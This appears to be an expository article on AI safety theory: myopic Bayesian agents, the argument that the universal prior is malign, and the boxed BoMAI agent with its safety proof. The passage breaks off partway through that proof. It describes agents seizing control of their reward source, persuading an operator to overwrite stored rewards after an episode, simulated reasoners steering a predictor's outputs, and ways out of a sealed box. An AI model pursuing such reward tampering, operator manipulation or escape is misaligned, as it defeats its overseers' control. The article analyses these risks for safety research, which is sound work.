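# Short-horizon agents and long-horizon goals inside their world-models

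## The agent's reward horizon and the goals inside its hypotheses

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to take the actions that bring more reward. Its behaviour depends partly on its reward horizon, which is how far into the future it counts rewards when choosing an action. A myopic agent has a short horizon and counts only the rewards up to the end of the current episode (a fixed block of steps) or the current answer.

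Safety researchers became interested in myopic agents because they worried about far-sighted ones. An agent that maximises reward over a long future has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that a capable enough agent could neutralise the people able to stop it and then collect the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime. An agent whose rewards stop at the end of the episode seems to have nothing to gain from a plan whose benefits come later.

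But the agent also has to predict what its actions will lead to, and the standard theoretical designs do this with a very large set of hypotheses. Some of these contain simulated reasoners whose own goals can extend years ahead. Does the short horizon of the reward stop such a hypothesis from steering the agent toward outcomes after the episode? Most work on this question is theoretical, consisting of proofs about idealised agents that nobody could run and informal arguments about where the proofs' assumptions fail.

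### How a Bayesian agent chooses an action

In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, episode $i$ has $m$ steps, numbered $0$ to $m-1$. At step $(i,j)$ the agent takes an action and receives an observation $o_{(i,j)}$ and a reward $r_{(i,j)}$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<(i,j)}$ is the record of everything before that step.

A world-model, or hypothesis, is a program $\nu$ that takes the history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent starts with a large collection of these programs and gives each a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights summing to 1. Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule:

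$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

Here $P_\nu(h)$ is the probability of the history's observations and rewards under $\nu$, given the actions. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the agent receives a reward that has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second. Their updated weights, called posterior weights, are 0.75 and 0.25. After three such steps, the odds are 27 to 1 in favor of the first.

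To plan, the agent has to turn the weighted collection into predictions, commonly in one of two ways. It can take the most probable model (the "maximum a posteriori", or MAP, model) and plan as if it were true, or it can use the mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. With the mixture, an odd hypothesis can change the agent's choice even if it has little weight. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.99 predicts a reward of 0.500 for action A and 0.505 for action B, while a hypothesis with weight 0.01 predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. An agent that plans with the MAP model picks B. The mixture predicts 0.505 for A and just under 0.500 for B, so an agent that uses it picks A. But with the MAP model, a hypothesis with a weight of only 0.2 controls the whole plan if no other hypothesis has more.

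The last stage is the choice itself. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps histories to actions. Cohen and colleagues define its value under a model $\nu$ as the expected sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<(i,j)}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \;\middle|\; h_{<(i,j)}\right]$$

The agent follows the policy with the highest value. The horizon appears in this formula only as the upper limit $m-1$. Changing that limit makes the agent more or less far-sighted and leaves everything else the same. The model appears as the subscript $\nu$ on the expectation, and the limit does not restrict it. The definition only requires the model to give probabilities for the next observation and reward, so a program can simulate a century of events, or what the operator will do next month, before it predicts the next reward.

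AIXI, an idealised agent, plans over the same kind of hypotheses but with a different horizon. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), it maximises the expected sum of rewards $r_k + \dots + r_{m_k}$, where $k$ is the current cycle and $m_k$ is a free parameter, normally far in the future. Hutter treats the choice of $m_k$ as the one significant arbitrary element in the theory. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists the time horizon or discounting scheme as a choice the designer makes separately from the agent's prior.

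A long horizon helps when rewards are delayed, as in Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for winning, where an agent that maximises just the next reward plays very badly. Hutter also notes that if nothing done in one episode affects any other, an agent with a long horizon makes the same choices as one that looks only to the end of the current episode. Their choices can differ when the effects of actions carry over between episodes, as they do in any world with people and computers in it. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI predictably goes wrong in such a world. One of its hypotheses is that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate the posterior, and if some policy exists for taking control of the key, AIXI will find it and carry it out.

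### The universal prior and the worlds inside it

The prior weights still need a source. The theory mostly uses the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

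The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter applies the same rule to environments: a program $q$ that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

This prior rules out nothing computable, and a predictor that uses it still learns fast. Solomonoff showed that if the data come from a computable distribution $\mu$, the expected squared errors of the predictions, summed over an infinite future, stay below roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Because this total is finite, the errors shrink to zero. However, no computer can calculate the prior exactly, so theorists use it as an ideal to reason about.

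A program's weight falls with its length but does not depend on its running time or memory use. A short program can therefore specify the laws and starting state of a world and simulate it until living things, and then thinking things, appear. Hutter assumes that the real world, including its noise, follows simple computable rules, so that a short program could describe it.

Even the hypothesis that the designers want the agent to find contains reasoners. Hutter expects that the environment the agent communicates with will eventually be humans. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and they accept that the agent must then simulate the entire world. An accurate model of a room with an operator in it contains a model of the operator, including the operator's plans for next year. Including these plans is harmless in itself, since the model uses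 them only to predict the operator.

A program could cause trouble if it simulates another world whose inhabitants work out that someone is using their world's output as a prediction, and choose that output for its effects on the user. Researchers call such reasoners consequentialists, and they call a hypothesis malign if a consequentialist controls its predictions. The universal prior gives malign hypotheses some weight, but whether it gives them much is contested.

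### Predictions that get tested and predictions that do not

Bayesian updating corrects a hypothesis only when its errors show up in the data. On-policy predictions concern actions the agent takes. Each of these actions produces an observation and a reward, and hypotheses that gave that outcome a low probability lose weight. Off-policy predictions concern actions the agent considers but doesn't take, so it gets no data to test them against.

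An outside observer who sees the whole history, including the agent's actions, faces an ordinary sequence-prediction problem, so the known error bounds apply. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses this argument to prove convergence. Cohen and colleagues prove a matching result for an agent that plans with its most probable model. They show that the model's predictions approach the truth under the policy the agent follows, provided the true environment had a positive prior weight. Neither argument covers actions the agent doesn't take. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the agent therefore learns the value of its own actions but can stay wrong about the others. Hutter wrote in 2003 that the agent's choices will become the best ones only if its predictions converge for the alternative outputs as well as for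 the actual one.

The dogmatic prior, from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), can make an agent keep following a policy even when the alternatives are much better. For any computable policy $\pi$ and small number $\varepsilon$, it includes a hypothesis that copies the ordinary universal mixture exactly for as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and predicts zero reward forever from the first deviation. This hypothesis gets prior weight one half, and the ordinary mixture gets $\varepsilon/2$. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. After rescaling, the dogmatic hypothesis holds $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating, which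 is less than $\varepsilon$. It therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

Even when an agent has a short horizon, a hypothesis can dictate what it does through predictions about untried actions, without losing any weight. This follows from Leike and Hutter's proof that, for any policy, some universal prior makes an agent with a finite lifetime follow that policy to the end. However, their dogmatic hypothesis contains no reasoner and has no goal, and they chose the prior by hand to produce the result. They also note that an extra exploration component can alleviate the problem.

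### Three claims about a myopic agent

Arguments that myopic agents are safe tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the agent has no reason of its own to affect the world after the episode. The second is that its model represents this fact correctly. The third is that no hypothesis can use the agent's choices for some other purpose.

The sum in the value formula stops at $m-1$, so rewards after the episode don't count. If later events also cannot change the rewards already counted, the agent gains no reward by affecting the outside world and so has no motive to do it. Cohen and colleagues design BoMAI, an episodic agent that runs in a sealed room, so that both conditions hold.

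They add that this settles only what is actually useless to the agent, whereas the agent acts on what its model predicts. They illustrate the difference with a computer's memory. One hypothesis says the reward equals what the operator gives, and another says it equals the number the computer stores. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two agree on every reward the agent has seen, and both can be accurate on-policy. But under the second hypothesis, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that ends with the memory cell being overwritten. Here the motive claim is true of the real situation and the model claim is false. The agent has settled on the wrong one of two hypotheses that fit its data equally well, and no simulated schemer is involved.

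The steering claim can fail even when the other two hold. Suppose the agent must show the operator one of two drafts, and either would really earn a reward of 0.6. A reasoner inside the agent's most probable hypothesis wants the operator to read draft A because of what the operator will then do next month. It can bring this about by making the hypothesis predict 0.6 for draft A and 0.5 for draft B, without giving the agent any goal about next month. The agent, still perfectly myopic, compares the predicted rewards within the episode and picks A. It receives the predicted 0.6, so the hypothesis keeps its weight, and the agent never finds out that the figure for draft B was false. This can happen even if the hypothesis is right that nothing after the episode affects this episode's reward.

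An agent that plans with the mixture is vulnerable in the same way. The two drafts have the same true value, so hypotheses that predict their values accurately leave the agent indifferent between them, and any nonzero weight on the reasoner's hypothesis then decides the choice.

The example assumes that the reasoner's hypothesis has enough weight, that the reasoner knows what choice the agent faces, and that its false predictions are never tested. How well these assumptions hold varies between real designs. A world-model that makes false predictions about untried actions meets the third almost automatically, while a system that asks a human for help whenever its hypotheses disagree removes many of the untested predictions. The simplest design to examine is a pure predictor that uses the universal prior. It takes no actions and receives no rewards.

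## A predictor with no goals that uses the universal prior

Suppose a machine receives a stream of bits and gives a probability for each one before it arrives. It starts from the universal prior, updates by Bayes' rule, and does nothing else. It has no rewards, so it has no reward horizon and no motive to affect anything. It sees the true bit after every prediction, so a reasoner inside one of its hypotheses can't use the trick from the two-drafts example, which was to give a false figure for an option that nobody tried.

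Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that a predictor with no goals could still steer the people who rely on it. In his setup, people feed it the bits from a camera and use its predictions to make economically significant decisions. He claimed that hypotheses containing consequentialists would probably have the most weight in those predictions, perhaps by far. The argument is informal and depends on the lengths of certain programs, which nobody has calculated.

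### From a short program to a false prediction

The users hope the predictor will settle on a program that simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also locate the camera, specify when to start reading, and describe how the device turns light into bits. Christiano points out that even picking out Earth among the planets takes some complexity, and that picking out one sensor takes far more. The intended program is therefore long enough that a shorter one could exist.

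*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) uses a made-up programming language to show how a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.) The language is Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program is to type `exec` with each letter repeated ten times, then put the real program in a quoted string, which `exec` runs as ordinary Python. Programs written this way would lose any safety property that the new language had and Python lacked. Xu worries that a simulated world could play the role of `exec` in the universal prior.

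A short program could specify such a world. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably run a physics rich enough for life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Since the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, the program can run its world until reasoners have evolved and spread. The program must also include an output rule, such as reading one particular cell at a fixed interval.

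The inhabitants eventually discover that their physics is simple. They infer that short programs generate their world, and that their actions therefore affect the universal prior. They can't observe which part of their world a program reads, but they can work out which output rules are simplest and send the same message through many of them at once. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life they might control the cells near the ones that were alive at the start.

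Their motive would be to influence other worlds. If people somewhere make decisions with the universal prior, anyone who controls its predictions has some control over those decisions. Xu imagines someone using it to choose which program to write and run next. The inhabitants could then steer the choice towards a program that creates them in that person's world. Only a few civilisations need to want this. If one in a thousand tries, their weight in the prior falls by about 10 bits.

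The inhabitants first have to predict well so that their hypothesis gains weight. They simulate other worlds, look for places where someone feeds data to the universal prior and acts on its predictions, and output the data they find there. As long as their output matches the camera's record, their hypothesis gains weight relative to most others. Then, at a prediction that matters to them, they change the output. The hypothesis loses weight once the true bit arrives, but by then the users may have acted on the false one.

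Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly for a million bits and then cheats need not be longer than one that stays honest. The switch would add length only if it were part of the program. Here the program contains a world's physics and an output rule, and the world's inhabitants decide to switch for their own reasons.

### Counting the bits

Let $L$ be the length of the intended program, including the bits that locate the camera, so that its weight is $2^{-L}$. The malign hypothesis requires a world that produces consequentialists who control an output rule and choose to use it to influence predictions. Let $B$ be the total penalty, in bits, for these requirements. The consequentialists must also happen to imitate this camera's record rather than another. If they picked records at random in proportion to the universal prior, they would pick this one with probability $2^{-L}$. The malign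 hypothesis would then have weight $2^{-(B+L)}$, which is less than the intended program's weight.

But the inhabitants have no interest in most records. They care about the ones that feed decisions. Suppose those records together hold a fraction $2^{-A}$ of the prior's weight. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants make each remaining record $2^{A}$ times more likely, and the cost of the malign hypothesis becomes

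$$L_{\text{malign}} = B + L - A.$$

It beats the intended program whenever $A$ is larger than $B$, however long the intended program is. The saving $A$ is often called the "anthropic update".

The intended program gets no such discount, as Cole Wyeth explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior does not favor data that reach a predictor, so it treats a stream of bits from inside a star or a dust cloud as a candidate like any other. The people using the predictor know that their data come from a place with intelligent life and a computer. The inhabitants know this too, and they use it when they choose records.

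Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended program is 500 bits long. The simple world takes 20 bits to specify, the output rule takes 25, and the one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone tries adds 10, so $B$ is 55. Suppose also that only one record in a quadrillion matters to a decision, which removes about 50 bits from the malign hypothesis, and that the inhabitants remove another 20 by favoring users of one version of the prior, so $A$ is 70. The malign hypothesis then takes 500 + 55 − 70 = 485 bits and has about 33,000 times the weight of the intended program. If the output rule takes 60 bits instead of 25, the malign hypothesis takes 520 bits and has about a millionth of the intended program's weight.

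The 20 bits for one version of the prior arise because a program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. A civilisation gets the most influence over users whose machine happens to give that civilisation's world a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. He adds 10 more for considering only the one decision in a thousand that is important. Christiano thought the starting weight of the consequentialists could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which would make $B$ only 20 to 30 bits.

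Xu also tries to count directly the bytes needed for the Game of Life. The shortest known implementation takes 6 bytes in one language, and a friend of his estimated that its information content is closer to 4 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and 2 for the output rule, and estimates a total of about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. He compares this with at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using the universal prior, for an important decision, with a particular machine.

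The consequentialists win easily on those figures, but the figures are weak. Nobody has shown that an 8-byte starting pattern is enough for intelligent life. The megabyte is a guess, and Xu concedes that it has "some cart-horse issues". His explicit fractions add up to a saving of at most 40 bits, which is less than the 128 bits in 16 bytes. The consequentialists need a large further saving to win, from ignoring all the worlds where nobody uses the prior, and Xu doesn't derive that saving.

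Wyeth quotes another version of the count from Wei Dai, in which the real world and the simulators' world have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program for the real predictor and a program for a simulated copy each need those laws, a starting state and a pointer to the predictor or the copy, so they have about the same length. If the simulators run a trillion copies, the copies together outweigh the original. Dai says he is assuming that civilisations which reach our stage fairly often go on to run such simulations. For Wyeth, the question is whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet. He doesn't know, but thinks the difference can't be large.

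### Whether the inhabitants can aim

Michael Cohen, first author on the BoMAI paper, argued in 2021 that malign models do not make up most of the universal prior. His main objection concerns the output rule. In the standard picture, a Turing machine computes on its work tapes and writes its result to a separate output tape. The inhabitants exist on the work tapes and nothing on the output tape affects them, so they never get any evidence about it.

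For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another machine with the same weight writes a 0. Cohen's example is a machine with 10 states, two work tapes and a binary alphabet. It has 80 situations, and in each one it can write 0, 1 or nothing, so there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules. Even inhabitants who understood the rest of the machine perfectly would have to treat all these rules as equally likely, and more intelligence would not help. Cohen adds that inhabitants who believed their world ran only while its output stayed accurate would see a deliberate error as suicide, and most of them would oppose it.

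Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know the output rule. They only need to make signals that are easier for a rule to pick up than a camera whose makers didn't consider how a Turing machine might read it. They could run unprecedented high-energy experiments, arrange star-sized clumps of matter, or build a quadrillion cameras. Nearly all output rules would miss both these signals and the original camera, but he thinks far more would pick up the signals.

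He also had an answer to the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the record so far is 0100 and the inhabitants want the users to expect a 1. They send 01001. A program that reverses every bit outputs 10110, which disagrees with the record at the first bit, so it drops out of the posterior. The remaining programs read the message as the inhabitants intended, and all predict a 1.

This reply seems right, and Cohen partly accepted it. He agreed that inhabitants who write a long string somewhere in their world make it slightly more likely to appear in the output, so they are not completely ignorant. But he argued that a short program could sample directly from the records that matter to decision-makers, and so get the same saving $A$ without containing anyone who might later change the output. He gave rough estimates for both routes, and a range for where his estimate might move after an hour's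 thought.

| What the program has to specify | Estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the records that matter | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to change a prediction later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with consequentialists** | **96** | |
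| **Direct program, no consequentialists** | **30** | 18–100 |

A gap of 66 bits would give the direct program about $10^{20}$ times the weight. Christiano disputed the comparison because the direct program has to recognise an important prediction somewhere in a simulated universe, which is complicated to define. He argued that consequentialists can instead produce whatever is easiest for a program to find, such as the highest-energy events or the most frequent sequence. He also noted that the two decisions in the table take 20 bits together, which implies that only one civilisation in a million tries. He found this surprisingly low but not indefensible. Cohen cut his estimate for the output from 40 bits to 25, which left the direct program 51 bits ahead. They still disagree about the lengths of these programs, which neither of them has written.

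Xu collects several more practical objections. One is that a simple output rule might start reading at the first moment of a world's history, long before anyone lives there to control it. But the intended program needs a late starting time too, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. A rule could also start reading when a particular pattern appears in one place. Another objection is that civilisations with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the exponential penalty on length may leave one simple world with most of the influence. If a hundred were equally strong, each could act with a probability of 1%. The objection that simulations take resources is harder to dismiss, because the inhabitants could use those resources at home. Xu treats it as an open empirical question whether the influence would be worth the resources.

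### A prior that no program can compute

In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a problem that the earlier exchanges had not addressed. Because the universal prior is uncomputable, inhabitants of a computable program can't simulate a world where someone uses it. Anyone they can simulate must use a computable substitute, and practical substitutes favor fast programs because a hypothesis that simulates a universe takes too long to run. The inhabitants' own world is a very slow program, so although they can influence the universal prior, they have little influence over the predictors used by people they can simulate.

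A second difficulty in the objection is timing. If the inhabitants simulate a user whose predictor runs their world as one of its hypotheses, the simulation contains a slower copy of the inhabitants. By the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads their output, the inhabitants have already passed that moment. So they would have to predict the user's future by reasoning ahead, perhaps over an extremely long period.

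One reply is that manipulating a process doesn't require running it. An expert on a panel that advises a government can guess which signals officials use to decide whom to trust and exploit them without building a copy of the government. Algorithms for the same prediction problem also differ greatly in efficiency, so reasoners inside a hypothesis may have found a better one than the predictor that runs them. Even on this reply, a predictor with perfect computational efficiency would not have the problem.

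Nostalgebraist doubted that one can treat the inhabitants as if they had the exact prior and correct for the error afterwards, because a small departure from an ideal sometimes changes the result completely. For example, a model of a wing that leaves out the thin layer of air next to its surface gets the forces badly wrong, however thin the layer is. The objection seems to defeat the literal story, in which the inhabitants find people who use the uncomputable prior. A version about computable predictors survives, but depends on how much weight the predictor gives to slow programs.

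Designers could reduce that weight. Xu discusses the speed prior, which penalises running time as well as length, and thinks it might make programs that simulate civilisations too slow to compete. Xu also reports a counterargument from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that a fast program can still run a search, and the search can find something with aims of its own. A commenter under Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replied that the time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the winning program might be another, more efficient induction algorithm, which could have goals too. Xu also suggests letting precise historical data determine the universal machine, so that outsiders can't predict which version of the prior the users will have. This would remove the saving from favoring one version if detailed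 histories are hard to simulate and the civilisations don't coordinate.

### Hypotheses about the predictor's own inputs

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thinks the universal prior is incidental to the problem. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy attributes the problem to "cartesian" hypotheses, which refer directly to the AI's own inputs and outputs. Such a hypothesis must describe a world and include a rule that connects that world to the input. The rule is long for an ordinary camera on an ordinary planet, but simulators who want a predictor to give their simulation a high probability can put their copy of its data where a short rule is enough to locate it.

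On this view, three things produce the problem: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses in the cartesian form, and enough reasoning ability to work out which kinds of world contain simulators. A penalty on running time removes none of them, and Kosoy expects neural networks to have the problem too. A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in such reasoning, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the malign hypotheses would win because they explain so many more bits. The second point assumes that the bit count favors these hypotheses, which is still disputed.

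David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the argument depends little on the universal prior, and offers a more general one. Wyeth was initially sceptical and changed his mind partly because of the point about inputs. Any predictor in our world is part of that world, and the universal prior doesn't take this into account.

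He still lists many conditions. The simulators' world must be simple, and it must evolve intelligence fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its people must care a great deal about other universes and have computing power to spare. The predictor must also be able to reason about them, at least approximately. Wyeth concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure whether the question matters outside theory. His post is the most recent in abramdemski's topic list *Malign Prior Arguments*, which was last edited in February 2026.

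### The horizon that a designer cannot set

If Christiano is right, the long-term goals belong to people inside a hypothesis. Their plans can run for billions of years, and the predictor's lack of goals doesn't shorten them. A designer can shorten an agent's horizon by lowering the limit $m-1$ in its value formula, but the predictor has no such formula. It already predicts one bit at a time without considering what each prediction will cause, so its horizon can't be made any shorter.

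Posterior weight still links the steps. A hypothesis that matched the first million bits carries the weight it kept into the next prediction, where the inhabitants can use it. The designer can change the other terms in the count, such as the penalty on running time, or let less depend on the predictions. Lowering the stakes would give consequentialists less reason to take part, though Xu notes that some might want to predict unimportant sequences for their own sake.

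Adding rewards and episodes to such a predictor would not break this link, because the agent keeps its posterior weights from one episode to the next even though its sum of rewards resets.

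## BoMAI, an episodic agent with a safety proof

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an episodic Bayesian agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presented it as an agent that eventually has no incentive to gain power outside the room where it runs. The paper was published at the AAAI conference in 2020, and Cohen and colleagues published an extended version in 2021. Although BoMAI could not be run, its designers could prove theorems about it.

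### Planning, and asking a mentor

BoMAI plans with its most probable world-model, written $\hat\nu^{(i)}$, which it picks at the start of episode $i$ and keeps for all $m$ steps.

An agent that only did this might never find out that its model was wrong about the options it rated badly. In some episodes, therefore, a human mentor chooses every action. BoMAI keeps a second set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy and updates them only in these episodes. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over. Let $w_i(\nu,\pi)$ be its current weight on world-model $\nu$ together with mentor policy $\pi$, and let $w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)$ be the weight after the mentor's episode. The expected information gain and the probability of calling the mentor are

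$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)\log\frac{w_{i+1}(\nu,\pi)}{w_i(\nu,\pi)}\right],\qquad p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\}.$$

The expectation is over the episodes BoMAI thinks could happen, and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Suppose BoMAI has two hypotheses left, each with weight 0.5, and one episode with the mentor would show which is true. The expected gain is then $\log 2$, about 0.69, so with $\eta = 1$ the mentor takes over with probability 69%. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the probability would be about 6%.

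In the comments on his 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained why he chose a human explorer for BoMAI. He argued that an agent exploring by itself out of curiosity would have to try killing everyone, to check whether doing so produced high reward.

BoMAI calls the mentor less often over time because it starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. If $p_i$ is the probability of calling the mentor in episode $i$, the information BoMAI expects from that episode is at least $p_i \, \mathrm{IG}_i$, which is proportional to $p_i^2$ when $p_i < 1$. The sum of all the $p_i^2$ therefore has a finite expected value, so $p_i$ goes to zero.

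BoMAI also eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, provided its prior gives positive weight to both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues show that the most probable model becomes accurate about the mentor's policy as well as the agent's own. The agent follows a policy that this model rates at least as highly as any other, so once the model is accurate about both, the agent's policy must be at least as good as the mentor's. The argument gives no guarantee about policies that neither of them follows.

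### The sealed room

BoMAI's actions are short texts on a screen. A human operator in the room with the computer reads them and types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer first completes the episode, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door unlocks. An operator starts the next episode after entering the room.

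Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI therefore has nothing to gain from affecting the outside world in any particular way, because it cannot do so until the operator leaves, and by then he has given all the rewards that count.

The argument depends on both the room and the short horizon. An episodic agent with an internet connection could hire someone to put pressure on the operator before the episode ended. A boxed agent that counted rewards from many episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside that would increase its reward after he came back.

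Information must not escape while the door is shut, even if the operator is trying to help the agent. In the 2021 paper's design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums around the glass and between the concrete layers, and a Faraday cage around the outside. He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up. The paper describes the operator's occupational risk from this as smaller than a coal miner's. One commenter on the forum post would not trust any box with a superintelligence, because the superintelligence may understand physics better than the box's builders. Cohen replied that a human body and a computer, each with a limited supply of energy, are very unlikely to have an unknown way of sending signals.

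### The reward that the computer stores

The room does not rule out the memory example from the first section. Its two hypotheses are the operator-entry model, in which the reward is the number the operator enters, and the stored-number model, in which the reward is the number the computer's memory later holds.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. BoMAI could instead spend its first two messages persuading the operator to run a script after he leaves. He gives nothing for those two messages and 0.6 for each of the remaining eight steps, or 4.8 in total. Half the time he runs the script, which replaces the stored rewards for those eight steps with 1s. In the operator-entry model, the plan still earns 4.8, so BoMAI works honestly. In the stored-number model, its expected reward is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 4.8 = 6.4$, so BoMAI tries to persuade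 him.

Both calculations add up the same ten rewards and count none from later episodes, but in the stored-number model, events after the episode can determine the values of those ten. A shorter horizon would not help, since even the reward for a single step stays in memory afterwards.

Data can't separate the two hypotheses either, because they make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. The one with more prior weight therefore stays more probable. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram of the real setup does not guarantee a well-behaved agent, and they turn to the prior.

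### A prior that charges for memory

BoMAI's prior favors world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions from one tape, reads random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards to an output tape. It also has two work tapes, a short one with a fixed length of $\ell$ cells and a long one with no limit. The long tape can move only between episodes, when the machine cannot write output.

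The operator-entry model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode, simulating the room on the short tape and the rest of the world afterwards on the long one. The stored-number model also has to write its rewards during the episode, but those rewards depend on what the operator does after he leaves. It therefore has to use the short tape to compute what he does at home and how that affects the computer.

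If $S$ is the number of internal states in the machine, the space it uses and its prior weight are

$$\mathrm{Space}(\nu)=\ell+\log_2 S,\qquad w(\nu)\propto\frac{\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}(\nu)}}{S^2N_S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells cut a model's weight by a factor of about a thousand, and with $\beta = 0.01$ they cut it by a factor of $10^{20}$. A model pays this charge once, whereas it loses weight again for each inaccurate prediction. A large, accurate model will therefore still overtake a small, inaccurate one in the end, and the charge matters most between models that predict equally well.

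Cohen's first version of the prior, in a 2019 post, limited running time and relied on an extra "amnesia antechamber" in the building. Christiano found that a program could evade the limit by working out its predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance, without penalty, and storing them in a table. The limit would then start to matter only once $N$ passed a number so large that no program could compute how large such numbers get. Cohen conceded the problem and changed the prior, then, for the AAAI version, replaced it with the memory penalty.

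### What makes a model benign

The theorem needs a precise definition of a world-model that gives the agent no reason to care about the outside world. This is difficult because a world-model is only a program, and real events do not cause its outputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore look at which real quantity the model's reward tracks.

A feature $F$ of the real world is any quantity between 0 and 1 that takes a value at least once between each action and the next, such as the last reward the operator entered. A world-model models $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same probability distribution as $F$ would have in reality if the agent took those actions. The model is benign if it models some feature whose value in episode $i$ does not depend on outside events caused by the actions of episode $i$.

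The operator-entry model is benign because the room is sealed, but the stored-number model is non-benign because the script is an outside event that the agent's messages caused. A model whose rewards don't correspond to anything recognisable is also non-benign.

The safety result rests on the Space Requirements Assumption. Let $\mu$ be the true environment as a world-model. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if its probabilities for the whole future, under the policy the agent follows, differ from $\mu$'s by at most $\varepsilon$. The assumption is that for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate, non-benign model uses more space than $\mu$. The rationale is that an accurate model has to represent the room anyway, and representing outside events during the episode takes extra memory. The assumption also implies that $\mu$ is benign, since $\mu$ is perfectly accurate and cannot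 use more space than itself.

### The Eventual Benignity Theorem

Given the two assumptions, the theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P\left[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is always benign}\right]=1.$$

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix an $\varepsilon$ small enough for the Space Requirements Assumption. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, with probability 1 there comes an episode after which the most probable model is always $\varepsilon$-accurate.
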